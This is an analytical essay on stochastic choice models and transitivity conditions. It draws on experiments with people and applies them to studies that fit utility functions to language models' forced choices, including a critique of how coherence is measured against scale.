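A chooser who seems sensible can violate strong transitivity. In an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, which He and Natenzon retell, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately picks it over the plain bicycle but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, because the child always chooses it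 over the plain one. Moderate transitivity requires only that the child choose it over the pony slightly more than half of the time.

In Thurstone's terms, the two bicycles make almost the same impression on the child at any given moment, so the difference between the impressions hardly varies and a small advantage decides the choice. A bicycle and a pony appeal to different wishes, so the difference between their impressions varies a great deal. Experiments on people have often found the same pattern.

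### Thurstone's model with unequal variances

Thurstone's model can break the strong condition even when impressions are independent, as long as some options fluctuate more than others. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have means of 1.1, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Thurstone's formula then gives

- $a$ over $b$: $\Phi(0.1/2.06) = 0.52$
- $b$ over $c$: $\Phi(1/0.71) = 0.92$
- $a$ over $c$: $\Phi(1.1/2.06) = 0.70$

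Strong transitivity fails because it would require at least 0.92 in the last line, but the moderate condition holds, since 0.70 is more than 0.52. The chooser has one set of utilities and no hidden rankings, but her impression of $a$ varies so much that it often falls below her impression of even a clearly worse option.

It holds for any means and standard deviations, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $s_{xy}$ be the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions of $x$ and $y$, which is $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$ when the impressions are independent. These standard deviations behave like distances, in that $s_{ac}$ is smaller than $s_{ab} + s_{bc}$. To check this, square both sides. The left becomes $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2$, and the right contains the same two terms plus others that are positive. If the means descend from $a$ to $b$ to $c$, it follows that

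$$\frac{\mu_a - \mu_c}{s_{ac}} \;\geq\; \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b) + (\mu_b - \mu_c)}{s_{ab} + s_{bc}} \;\geq\; \min\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{s_{ab}},\; \frac{\mu_b - \mu_c}{s_{bc}}\right)$$

The second step works like average speed. If a car covers one stretch of road at 30 kilometres an hour and another at 90, its average speed lies between the two. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, the probability of $a$ over $c$ is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. It is strictly greater unless all the means are equal, in which case all three probabilities are one half. In the example the three expressions are 0.53, 0.40 and 0.05.

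He and Natenzon prove this for correlated impressions too, which covers the two bicycles, and they also prove the converse. If a finite set of choice probabilities meets the moderate condition, we can write each one as an increasing function of a utility gap divided by a distance between the two options. They call this the moderate utility model. The distance expresses how different the options are, and so how hard they are to compare. If the divisor need not obey the triangle inequality, the model is weaker and is equivalent to weak transitivity.

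Chawla and colleagues test language models for strong transitivity, which they say all random utility models satisfy, including Thurstone's. This is true of random utility models as they define them, with independent and identically distributed noise, but not of Thurstone's law with unequal standard deviations. A language model that fails the test could therefore still have a single ranking and fluctuate more about some options than about others.

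A real cycle is stronger evidence, because no Thurstone model with normal noise can produce one. But a single chooser with a different kind of noise could. Suppose her impression of the horse is 2, 4 or 9, her impression of the kayak is 1, 6 or 8, and her impression of the money is 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances and independently of one another. Each option averages 5, yet she picks the horse over the kayak in five trials out of nine, the kayak over the money in five out of nine, and the money over the horse in five out of nine. Dice numbered this way are called non-transitive dice. Such noise would be odd in a chooser, but a researcher who infers several rankings from a cycle is assuming that it is absent.

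### How easily data could refute each model

A good fit is weak evidence for a model that permits almost any pattern. To compare how much the conditions rule out, we can check which probabilities each allows for choosing $a$ over $c$ when the other two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. We can also check how often three random numbers between 0 and 1, used as the choice shares for three pairs, would satisfy each condition by chance.

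| Condition | Implied by | Allowed values of $P(a \text{ over } c)$ | Random triples that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | any distribution over rankings | 0.4 to 1 | 67% |
| Weak transitivity | weak utility model | 0.5 to 1 | 75% |
| Moderate transitivity | Thurstone model with unequal variances | above 0.6 | 50% |
| Strong transitivity | identical independent noise | 0.8 or more | 25% |
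| Odds multiply | Bradley–Terry model | 0.857 only | practically none |

With only three options, then, half of all random data would satisfy the moderate condition, so we would learn very little from a model passing it. More options make the conditions far more demanding. He and Natenzon count the ways to order the pairs from most to least lopsided. Of the orderings that weak transitivity permits, the moderate condition permits two thirds with three options, less than a quarter with four and less than one in seventeen with five, and the fraction keeps shrinking towards zero as options are added.

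Choices can satisfy weak transitivity and still violate the triangle inequality, even though the triangle inequality looks like the loosest condition in the example. A chooser might pick $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ with probability 0.95 each, and $a$ over $c$ with probability 0.51. Her choices satisfy weak transitivity because all three probabilities are above one half. But the probabilities of choosing $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, and $c$ over $a$ sum to 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.49 = 2.39, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no distribution over rankings could generate her choices. Models that answer most questions almost deterministically can easily fail in this way. When Wasson and colleagues tested five language models on moral dilemmas, fewer sets of answers fitted a distribution over rankings than fitted weak transitivity.

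Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality for every set of three options, but with six options it does not guarantee that some distribution over rankings produces the choice probabilities. He and Natenzon adapt an example in which the chooser always picks 1 and 2 over 3, 2 and 4 over 5, and 1 and 4 over 6. Any ranking that fits these choices can satisfy at most one of "3 over 4", "6 over 2" and "5 over 1". For instance, a ranking that puts 3 over 4 also puts 2 over 3 and 4 over 6, so it must put 2 over 6. The other two pairs conflict in similar ways. Under any distribution over rankings, the probabilities of the three statements therefore sum to at most 1. In the example they are about 0.53, 0.40 and 0.40, which sum to more than 1, yet the remaining probabilities can be chosen so that moderate transitivity holds.

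Larger menus offer a further test of the population reading. Someone who takes the horse from a menu of five options ranks it above the other four, so she would also take it from any smaller menu that included it. Adding options can therefore never raise the share of people who choose an option already on the menu, a property economists call regularity. Forced choices between two outcomes cannot test regularity because the menu never changes size. According to He and Natenzon, the property is reasonable for a population of consistent consumers, but they doubt that it suits the choices of one individual.

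### Whether a utility representation comes cheap

*Incoherent Values?* says philosophers often argue that "representations like this come cheap", citing Isaacs (2014), *Duty and knowledge*, as an example. If any behaviour can be represented by a utility function, we learn nothing about a language model by finding one for it.

Whether that is so depends on who decides what counts as an option. Suppose a model always picks the horse over the kayak, the kayak over the money and the money over the horse. An analyst can treat "the money when the alternative is a horse" and "the money when the alternative is a kayak" as two different options, and do the same for the horse and the kayak. She then gives a utility of 1 to whatever the model picked and 0 to whatever it rejected, and the cycle disappears. Any set of choices can be represented this way, but the representation predicts nothing, since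 she can write it only after seeing the answers.

If the analyst has to fix the list of options beforehand, few patterns of choice fit a utility function. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a chooser who gives one firm answer to each pair can answer them in about 35 trillion ways. Only about 3.6 million of these follow a ranking, so random answers would follow one about once in ten million tries. The conditions on choice probabilities exclude still more patterns. A strict model could therefore easily fail to predict the choice shares for pairs it was not fitted to, so successful predictions are evidence for it.

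Part of the objection still holds, because judgments of weight or prestige can be as orderly as preferences. Even a program that always picks the option with the longer description makes transitive choices, barring ties. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about morality, arguing that transitive answers are necessary for a model to be weighing moral values but could also come from a process with no moral content.

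*Incoherent Values?* proposes the harder test of whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. It strengthens or weakens the feature that makes an outcome attractive and checks whether the model's choices change accordingly. A program that always picked the longer description would fail when the better outcome was described in fewer words. A model that had learned which outcomes people generally consider better would pass, so the test rules out some explanations but leaves more than one.

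### Whose preference a pooled frequency measures

In the usual experiment, each instance of a language model answers one question, and the researcher then discards the conversation. The data contain choice shares for every pair of options, but they don't show how the same instance would have answered two different questions. Without that information, many populations cannot be told apart.

Suppose every instance prefers both a horse and a donkey to either a kayak or a canoe. In one population, half of the instances rank the options horse, donkey, kayak, canoe, and the other half rank them donkey, horse, canoe, kayak. In another population, half rank them horse, donkey, canoe, kayak, and half rank them donkey, horse, kayak, canoe. The instances that rank the horse first prefer the kayak to the canoe in the first population and the canoe to the kayak in the second, so the populations have no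 ranking in common. Yet they produce identical choice shares for every menu of these options. It is a known weakness of the random utility model that choice shares may not identify a unique mixture of rankings. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021) offer a more structured model in *Progressive Random Choice*, partly because it identifies the mixture uniquely.

When instances give one-letter answers to an identical prompt, it is doubtful that each has its own ranking. All the instances compute practically the same logits, so nothing before the random draw distinguishes an instance that will answer "horse" from one that will answer "kayak". There is therefore no fact about how that particular instance ranks canoes. The weights might still compute the probabilities by blending several points of view, but every instance would then contain the same blend. Lasting differences between instances can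 arise only once their conversations contain different text.

Pooled utilities could therefore belong to the weights, to individual instances, or to a mixture of characters the weights can produce, and each possibility requires different evidence.

If a model's weights hold a single set of utilities, those utilities should appear in every condition that the researcher regards as equivalent. Reordering the options, changing the wording slightly or adding unrelated text earlier in the prompt should not change the ranking, apart from noise. The researcher has to check this before pooling the conditions, because averaging can make inconsistent choices look coherent. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when the options appear in one order, and always makes the opposite choices when they are swapped. No distribution over rankings fits either set of answers. Averaged together,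 they give 50 per cent for every pair, which does fit such a distribution and looks like indifference.

Wasson and colleagues put the same moral trade-offs to each model in twelve versions, combining six levels of severity with two orders of the vignettes. When they averaged over the versions, four of the five models had a single consistent ranking of moral principles, and all four rankings were similar. For Gemini, the averaged answers fitted a distribution over rankings, although none of the twelve separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a model may reasonably weigh principles differently when the harm is worse, but the order of the vignettes is no reason to weigh them differently. In either case, a ranking that appears in none of a model's separate sets is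 a poor candidate for the ranking in its weights.

If the utilities belong to instances, a researcher needs several answers from the same conversation. Suppose the horse gets 70 per cent of the pooled answers and the researcher asks each instance twice. If every instance keeps one ranking throughout, its two answers will always agree. If each answer is a fresh noisy draw, they will agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Memory complicates this test with people, and the problem is worse with language models because the model computes the second answer from text that includes the first. An instance may repeat its first answer just to be consistent with what it has written.

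One experiment, which can't be run on people, tests whether an instance of a language model has its own ranking of options. The researcher lets the instance write a page of reasoning about what matters to it, copies the conversation at that point, and samples many continuations, none of which contains the others' answers. She then does the same with other instances. If continuations of the same conversation agree with each other much more than continuations of different conversations do, and the agreement extends to options that the reasoning never mentioned, there is some basis for attributing a ranking to the instance. The experiment wouldn't show how long the ranking lasts once the conversation turns to other subjects.

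On the remaining view, the utilities belong to characters. *Incoherent Values?* describes theoretical work according to which a language model learns many possible personas from its training text and role-plays one of them in conversation. Chawla and colleagues propose a similar idea, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Their statistical model has several sets of Bradley–Terry scores, each with its own weight. For every comparison, it draws one set afresh and uses those scores to make a noisy choice. The model therefore does not assume that an instance stays in one character for a whole conversation.

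Each set of scores, with its noise, defines a distribution over rankings, so any mixture of them does too. The proposal must therefore still satisfy the triangle inequality, and plural values alone cannot explain answers that violate it. If a mixture fits better than a single set of scores, that is limited evidence for plural values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from one ranking with correlated noise unless it models the correlations explicitly.

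Chawla and colleagues also asked language models which of two American cities had more people, and several models' answers again required more than one set of scores. In two of the components for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Denver, the nineteenth largest city in the country, ranked third out of fifty, and in the dominant component it ranked forty-first. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it would be implausible to conclude from it that the model contains characters with different tastes in cities. Separate components in moral or personal questions might come from a similar confusion about the facts of the case or about what the question means.

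To attribute the components to characters, a researcher would have to identify them from something other than the choices she inferred them from. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking at the topics in the models' written reasoning or at the models' internal activations. For example, the instances whose reasoning appeals to duty might be the ones whose answers follow one component. If so, their answers should also follow that component on questions the researcher did not use to find it.

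## What experiments on people show about inconsistent choices

People also change their answers when they face the same choice again. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) gave people the same 100 choices between pairs of options on two occasions, and used the answers to compare expected utility theory with several generalisations of it.

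*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) reports a study in which 327 people chose twice between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs from a series of five. They changed their choice the second time in about 16 per cent of cases. They did so most often, about one time in five, when the two gambles were next to each other in the series. For one pair that was further apart, they did so 7 per cent of the time.

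With more repeats, almost everyone changes an answer at some point. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues had 103 students choose from each of 37 pairs of lotteries four times, in random order. The students gave the same answer all four times in 81 per cent of cases, but all but three students changed their answer to at least one pair.

### Tversky's gambles

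In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky made a stronger claim, that some people's preferences are circular. He used five gambles in which larger prizes had smaller chances. In 2007 dollars, they ranged in even steps from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$28 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$22.40. Tversky thought that some people ignore a difference of one chance in 24 and choose the larger prize, but choose the better chance when the difference is large. Such a person picks each gamble over the one with the next smaller prize, but picks the gamble with the smallest prize over the one with the largest.

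Eight students chose between all ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, with other questions in between to keep them from remembering their answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it in most of the 20 trials. By this measure, some students violated weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that their majority choices formed a cycle.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reply in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that one person's majority choices can form a cycle for the same reason as those of Anna, Ben and Carla. In their example, a student offers a professor two meeting places at a time, and she always takes the nearer one. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her ranking of the places depends on the day. Over a term, her majority choices form a cycle.

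They therefore tested whether each student's choices fitted some distribution over rankings. With five gambles, this requires 20 triangle inequalities to hold, two for each set of three gambles. Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. Tversky had also selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, so the one significant result may be due to chance.

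Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students and no preselection. They added a set of gambles with equal average winnings and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices. Of the 54 combinations of student and gamble set, two violated the inequalities significantly, both from the same student. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce two or three such violations by chance.

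A test can also find few violations because it is weak. To check for this, the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of probabilities that no distribution over rankings could produce, and the test rejected 77 per cent of them. It may reject mild cycles less often, because their probabilities are close to ones that a distribution over rankings could produce.

Their data also show why counting cycles is a poor test of transitivity. The student with the two significant violations produced 29 cycles with one set of gambles and 46 with the other. In twelve other cases a student produced more than 29 cycles without significantly violating the inequalities. Someone who is nearly indifferent among all five gambles answers almost at random, which produces many cycles.

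### Birnbaum's objection to choice shares

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence for intransitive preferences is thin, but he argues that choice shares can hide them. Suppose that in two thirds of sessions a chooser prefers the horse to the kayak, the kayak to the money and the money to the horse, and that in the other third all three preferences are reversed. Her preferences form a cycle in every session, yet her choice shares match those of Anna, Ben and Carla, so they satisfy the triangle inequality. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by asking all three questions in one session and keeping each session's answers together.

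Regenwetter and colleagues also assume that every answer is an independent draw from the distribution over rankings. For one pair in the study of 327 people, about 146 people would have switched if their answers were independent, but only 71 did. Lasting differences between people would explain the gap, and they are a problem for any analysis that pools people. Birnbaum also found signs of dependence within individuals. For 15 of the 18 students in the new experiment, answers from two rounds agreed less when the rounds were further apart, which suggests that the students' preferences drifted during the session.

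In his own model, a person has fixed true preferences within a block of trials and makes independent errors. If she errs on a given pair with probability $e$, she gives different answers to two presentations of it with probability

$$2e(1-e)$$

because she must err on exactly one of them. A switching rate of 18 per cent therefore implies an error rate of 10 per cent. For the 327 people, the estimated error rates were between 4 and 13 per cent. The model fitted the repeated answers for all ten pairs, while the assumption of independent choices failed for all ten. Birnbaum reports an estimate that only about 1 per cent of these people had truly intransitive preferences. Among the 183 most consistent participants, 77 per cent had the same transitive ranking and 9 per cent had its exact reverse.

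One of the 18 students may be an exception. On 12 of 20 rounds, that student's choices among four of the gambles formed the same cycle. Birnbaum calculates that the probability of this would be 0.008 if the choices were transitive and independent. But there were five ways to pick four gambles from five, and so five chances to find such a cycle, so he leaves open whether it was real.

The argument over independence continued when Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, objected in *Reply* (2013) that Birnbaum's later tests had unknown false-alarm rates and that the results did not replicate within the same participant. Both sides doubt Tversky's original finding, however, and according to *Risky decision making* (2016), later attempts to reproduce it failed.

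When a language model answers the same prompt in separate conversations, its answers are independent by construction. The independence assumption that Birnbaum disputes for people therefore holds for the model, but separate conversations don't provide the combinations of answers that his method needs.

### Four explanations that give the same formula

Researchers disagree about why people's choices vary. They have proposed at least four explanations, each of which leads to the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model under suitable assumptions.

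One explanation is that preferences themselves change with mood, information or circumstances. If the utilities vary with independent Gumbel noise, Luce's formula follows.

On the error explanation, preferences are stable but the chooser sometimes misjudges them. In the drift diffusion model from psychology, she collects noisy evidence about the two options until the total reaches a threshold $b$ in favour of $x$ or $-b$ in favour of $y$. At each moment the evidence changes by $\alpha(u_x - u_y)$ plus random noise with variance 1. In continuous time, she chooses $x$ with probability

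$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2b\alpha(u_x - u_y)}}$$

A higher threshold makes her slower and more accurate. If $2b\alpha = 1$, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

A third possibility is that attention takes effort. In 2015 the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay studied a chooser who does not know how good the options are. Learning about them takes effort in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty. It is rational for her to stop before she is sure, so she sometimes picks the worse option. Her choice probabilities follow Luce's formula, with an extra factor for how likely she was to choose each option before looking. If the options seem equally promising beforehand, that factor cancels, leaving Luce's formula.

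Finally, she may want to mix. Mark Machina proposed in 1985 that people can prefer a random mixture of two options to either option alone. Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki developed a model in 2015 in which the chooser selects the probabilities themselves, and *Deliberately Stochastic*, a later paper on deliberate mixing, connects their model with uncertainty about one's own tastes. Suppose she picks the probability $p$ of taking $x$ so as to maximise

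$$p\,u_x + (1-p)\,u_y + \lambda\,[-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)]$$

The bracket is the entropy of the mixture, and $\lambda$ is the weight she gives it. The entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when she always picks the same option. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{u_x - u_y}{\lambda}$, which is the logistic curve again. With $\lambda = 1$ and a utility gap of 0.69, she takes the horse in two trials out of three.

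If the formula fits perfectly, the researcher learns the utility gap divided by some scale, but not whether that scale reflects changeable moods, a low threshold for deciding, the effort of attention or a taste for variety. If the kayak choices are errors, the chooser would be better off with the horse every time, but if she wants the mixture, she would be worse off. The softmax step in a language model also solves this maximisation problem, with the temperature as $\lambda$, although nothing in the sampling software corresponds to a taste for variety.

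The explanations can make identical predictions even when one assumes transitive preferences and the other does not. Birnbaum describes a hypothetical chooser who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but errs on these pairs with probabilities of 0.21, 0.41 and 0.41. A second chooser never errs but draws a new transitive ranking for every question. With suitable probabilities for the rankings, the second chooser gives every combination of answers as often as the first.

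### The same question three times in a row

To separate the explanations, researchers have to change how they ask the questions. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students choices between lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected round. In one part of the experiment, the repeats were far apart and the students did not know about them. In another, the experimenters told the students beforehand that they would ask the same question three times in a row.

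Ninety per cent of the students switched at least once when the repeats were far apart, and 71 per cent did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on four questions where neither option was clearly better, such as a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a lottery that paid between 32 and 56. On this question, 45 per cent of students switched when the repeats came in a row. In one version of each question, students could also pay a token, worth five cents, to have their choice made by a simulated coin flip, and 29 per cent did so at least once.

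Errors of judgement do not easily explain why students switched lotteries when a question was repeated in a row. Someone who has just compared two lotteries and knows that she will see them again immediately has no reason to compare them afresh. On the hard questions, students took a median of seven seconds for the first answer and two seconds for each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Most of those who switched on back-to-back repeats said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. Hedging makes sense under the payment rule, because a student who picks one lottery twice and the other once has a mixture of the two if that question is drawn.

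Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate mixing was the main cause of inconsistency, but they acknowledge that their test assumes no new random disturbance affects utility between consecutive questions. If one does, changing preferences would also explain the switches. The drift diffusion model would explain them too if the chooser samples new evidence for each repeat.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix their choices when an experiment makes it obvious that they can, though they suggest that announcing the repeats may have encouraged switching. They deny that a wish to mix explains ordinary inconsistency, when repeats are far apart. In the earlier experiment, the lotteries' average winnings differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones. Students may therefore have switched on the hard questions because the lotteries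 were close in value. When the researchers added 30 pairs, most of them with intermediate gaps, students switched less as the utility gap grew.

They also asked the same 103 students to state the mixture they wanted for each pair, in steps of a quarter. The students chose a true mixture 945 times, and it matched the proportions in their own four earlier choices in only 15 per cent of these cases. Even someone who drew four answers at random with her preferred odds would produce an exact match only about 40 per cent of the time. In 45 per cent of the cases where students asked for an even mixture, they had earlier chosen the lottery with the higher average winnings all four times.

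Closeness in value does not seem to explain all deliberate mixing, though. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) fixed one option, varied the other and let people randomise at each step. Most people chose to randomise in most questions, over ranges of values that the researchers call "very large". Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people the same choice twenty times at once and found that some mixed even when one option was better in every relevant respect. Most theories that derive mixing from preferences cannot explain this.

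The most likely explanation is therefore that when the same question is repeated far apart, people switch mostly because of noise and because the options are close in value. When they can see the repeats together, a desire to mix their choices adds to the switching. Instances of a language model in separate conversations cannot coordinate to split their choices between the options, because none can see the others' answers. A model could mix only if training had made its probabilities for the two answer letters nearly equal, or if it wrote in its reasoning that it would pick at random.

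### Inferring preferences from noisy choices

Economists routinely estimate utilities from inconsistent choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that this is justified only if people err more often the closer they are to indifference, and their data support that condition for lotteries. In the earlier experiment, the students were inconsistent on about half of the hard pairs and 1.5 per cent of the easy ones.

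We can most safely call a choice an error when we can check it against something other than the person's choices. Birnbaum gives the example of two gold coins weighing 100 and 105 grams. A person who lifts each once will judge the lighter one heavier about 20 per cent of the time. We wouldn't infer that she wants less gold, and a scale can confirm her mistake. No scale can check a choice between a horse and a kayak, so the researcher has to assume that a stable preference lies behind the varying choices.

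Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in 2016. They use the term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as psychological mistakes and then reconstructing the preferences a person would have revealed without them. In their view, this presupposes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts them, and psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Suppose someone takes cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit comes first. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might still choose differently in the two cases. She may find whatever comes first more tempting, without making any error of reasoning.

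Their criticism also applies to fitted utilities, because a researcher who calls the variation around Bradley–Terry scores "noise" is making a claim about the chooser that the fit did not test.

A defender of purification could show the chooser both of her answers and ask her whether either was a mistake. Agranov and Ortoleva asked something close to this in their questionnaire. Two independent coders classified the explanations of students who had switched between consecutive repeats, and they agreed on 52 students. None of the 52 described the switch as a mistake, while 41 said they had switched on purpose, six said they had changed their minds and one was indifferent.

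## Utility models fitted to forced choices by language models, and the claim about scale

Economists who estimate utilities from people's inconsistent choices assume that those choices reflect something stable. Mazeika and colleagues applied the same approach to language models in *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025). They conclude that language models have coherent value systems, that this coherence increases with scale, and that larger models increasingly use these values to make decisions. The fitted utilities do show that large models rank a very mixed set of outcomes fairly consistently. It is less certain that the ranking reflects preferences, or that larger models are more coherent and not just more decisive.

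### From prompts to fitted utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some outcomes affect the model, such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or receiving \$10. Others affect the world, such as an asteroid impact or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and a few concern AI, such as Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs.

They put these outcomes to 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and five proprietary models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Grok-2 from xAI. Their appendix lists 28 open models, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters (weights).

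The researchers turn each pair of outcomes into two prompts, one for each order, and the model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. They pool the twenty answers into one choice share. With 500 outcomes there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Asking about all of them would take about 2.5 million queries per model, so the researchers ask about only about $2N \log_2 N$ pairs for $N$ outcomes, roughly 9,000, or 7 per cent of the total.

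A program selects these pairs in rounds. It starts with a random set in which every outcome appears equally often, collects the answers and fits a first set of utilities. Among the pairs it has not yet asked about, it then looks for those whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. It asks about a random batch of these, refits the utilities and repeats. Most of its questions are about pairs whose order is in doubt, since we learn very little from a model's choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method predicts choices better than random selection does with the same number of queries. But the pairs it collects are closer in utility than typical pairs, which affects any percentage computed over them.

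The last step is to fit Thurstone's model by finding a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, so that the predicted choice shares come as close as possible to the observed ones. The means serve as the utilities. Because the variances can differ, this version is less restrictive than Thurstone's Case V, and choices can fit it while violating strong stochastic transitivity.

### The measures of coherence

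Mazeika and colleagues use the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, as a proxy for scale, and compare each measure with those scores.

Mazeika and colleagues define decisiveness as the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over pairs. It rose with MMLU score. In the conference version of the study, they report 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 58.7 per cent for a dummy model that answers A or B at random. The dummy scores more than 50 per cent because twenty coin flips rarely split ten to ten, and the larger side gets 58.8 per cent of them on average. They interpret decisiveness as a sign of completeness, although they accept that a model could be decisive and still arrange its preferences at random.

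To measure transitivity, they draw three outcomes at random and compute the probability that the model's choices among them form a cycle. This probability fell sharply as MMLU scores rose, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. The conference version gives the logarithm of the probability, which is −0.484 for the random dummy and −1.61 for GPT-4o. These are presumably base-ten logarithms, because natural logarithms would put the dummy at 62 per cent, and coin flips form a cycle only about a quarter of the time. If so, the dummy's rate is about 33 per cent and GPT-4o's about 2.5 per cent, so GPT-4o is not among the models below 1 per cent.

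The main measure is held-out accuracy. The researchers fit the utilities to some of the pairs and use them to predict the others. A prediction counts as correct if the model chose the outcome with the higher utility in most of its answers. GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of held-out pairs, and the dummy's 50.3 per cent. Across models, the correlation between this accuracy and MMLU score was 0.756.

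The researchers also tested whether the utilities follow the expected utility rule. They offered lotteries, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing, alongside ordinary outcomes, fitted a utility for each lottery, and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.874. For events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself, the correlation was −0.676. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly what one would expect from the utilities of the individual candidates.

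This result is more informative than a good ranking because it connects two scales that need not agree. Distances on Thurstone's scale come from how often a chooser wavers, while those on von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from how she values gambles. A chooser could have perfectly orderly Thurstone utilities and still value every gamble below the average of its prizes. But measurement error may explain part of the trend. If a small model's answers are noisy, the estimated utilities of the lottery and its prizes will be noisy too, and the gap between them will tend to be larger.

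In a related test, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states, and different probabilities of getting from each start to each end. They checked whether the utilities of the starting states matched those of a chooser who cared only about the end states. The match was closer for models with higher MMLU scores, and much worse when the researchers substituted implausible probabilities, so that, for instance, hard work made a promotion less likely. They conclude that models value some outcomes as means to others. But someone who had only read that hard work is good would rate it the same way, without working out where it leads.

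Finally, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, and checked whether it named the option to which it had given the highest utility in forced choices. The share of matching answers rose with MMLU score and exceeded 60 per cent in the largest models. This is evidence that the utilities do not depend entirely on the letters A and B. However, the test only compares one stated answer with another, since the model never acts on its choice, and even the largest models named a different option in up to four answers in ten.

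### How much a good fit rules out

A model with 1,000 parameters cannot fit every possible pattern of choices over 124,750 pairs. Only 998 of the parameters are free, because the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

Counting the possible rankings shows how much a utility model restricts the answers. Five hundred outcomes can be ranked in about $2^{3767}$ ways, so about 3,800 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one ranking. That ranking predicts the choice in every pair, including the remaining 121,000 or so, whose answers could each have gone the other way. The random dummy's utilities have just as many parameters, but they predict held-out pairs no better than chance. The 92 per cent is therefore a real finding about GPT-4o, whose answers put outcomes as different as kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroids into something close to a single order.

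The order may still be coarse. Suppose a chooser sorts the 500 outcomes into six grades of equal size, always picks the outcome with the better grade, and has no consistent order within a grade. Five pairs in six involve different grades, and her choices on those are fully predictable. Predictions on the remaining pairs are right half of the time, so overall accuracy is about 92 per cent. With only two grades, it would be 75 per cent. This calculation assumes that the held-out pairs are typical of all pairs. If they are as close as the ones the adaptive method selects, 92 per cent requires a much finer ranking.

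Accuracy of this kind also tests only the ranking. If a model chooses the horse over the kayak 95 per cent of the time, a prediction of 56 per cent counts as correct, but if it chooses the horse 51 per cent of the time, a prediction of 49 per cent counts as wrong. High accuracy therefore does not show that the distances between utilities are right, and the results on lotteries and exchange rates depend on those distances.

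### Decisiveness and coherence

The measures are less independent than they look, because a chooser that becomes more decisive will do better on several of them even if its ranking of the options stays the same.

Consider three options with a definite order, and a chooser who follows that order on each pair with probability $p$ and reverses it otherwise. Her answers form a cycle in two cases. Either she follows the order on the two neighbouring pairs and reverses it on the outer pair, or she does the opposite. The probability of a cycle is therefore

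$$p^2(1-p) + (1-p)^2p = p(1-p)$$

The chance of a cycle is 21 per cent at $p = 0.7$, 9 per cent at 0.9, and just under 1 per cent at 0.99. The ranking is the same in each case and only the noise differs. Lowering the sampling temperature of a model that answers with one letter would reduce its cycles in the same way.

A chooser who answered every pair firmly but arbitrarily would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, so the largest models' rate of below 1 per cent shows that they have an order over the options. Small models produce cycles more often, which could mean that they have no order, or that they have one and follow it less reliably. Only the first explanation would support the claim that coherence *emerges* with scale.

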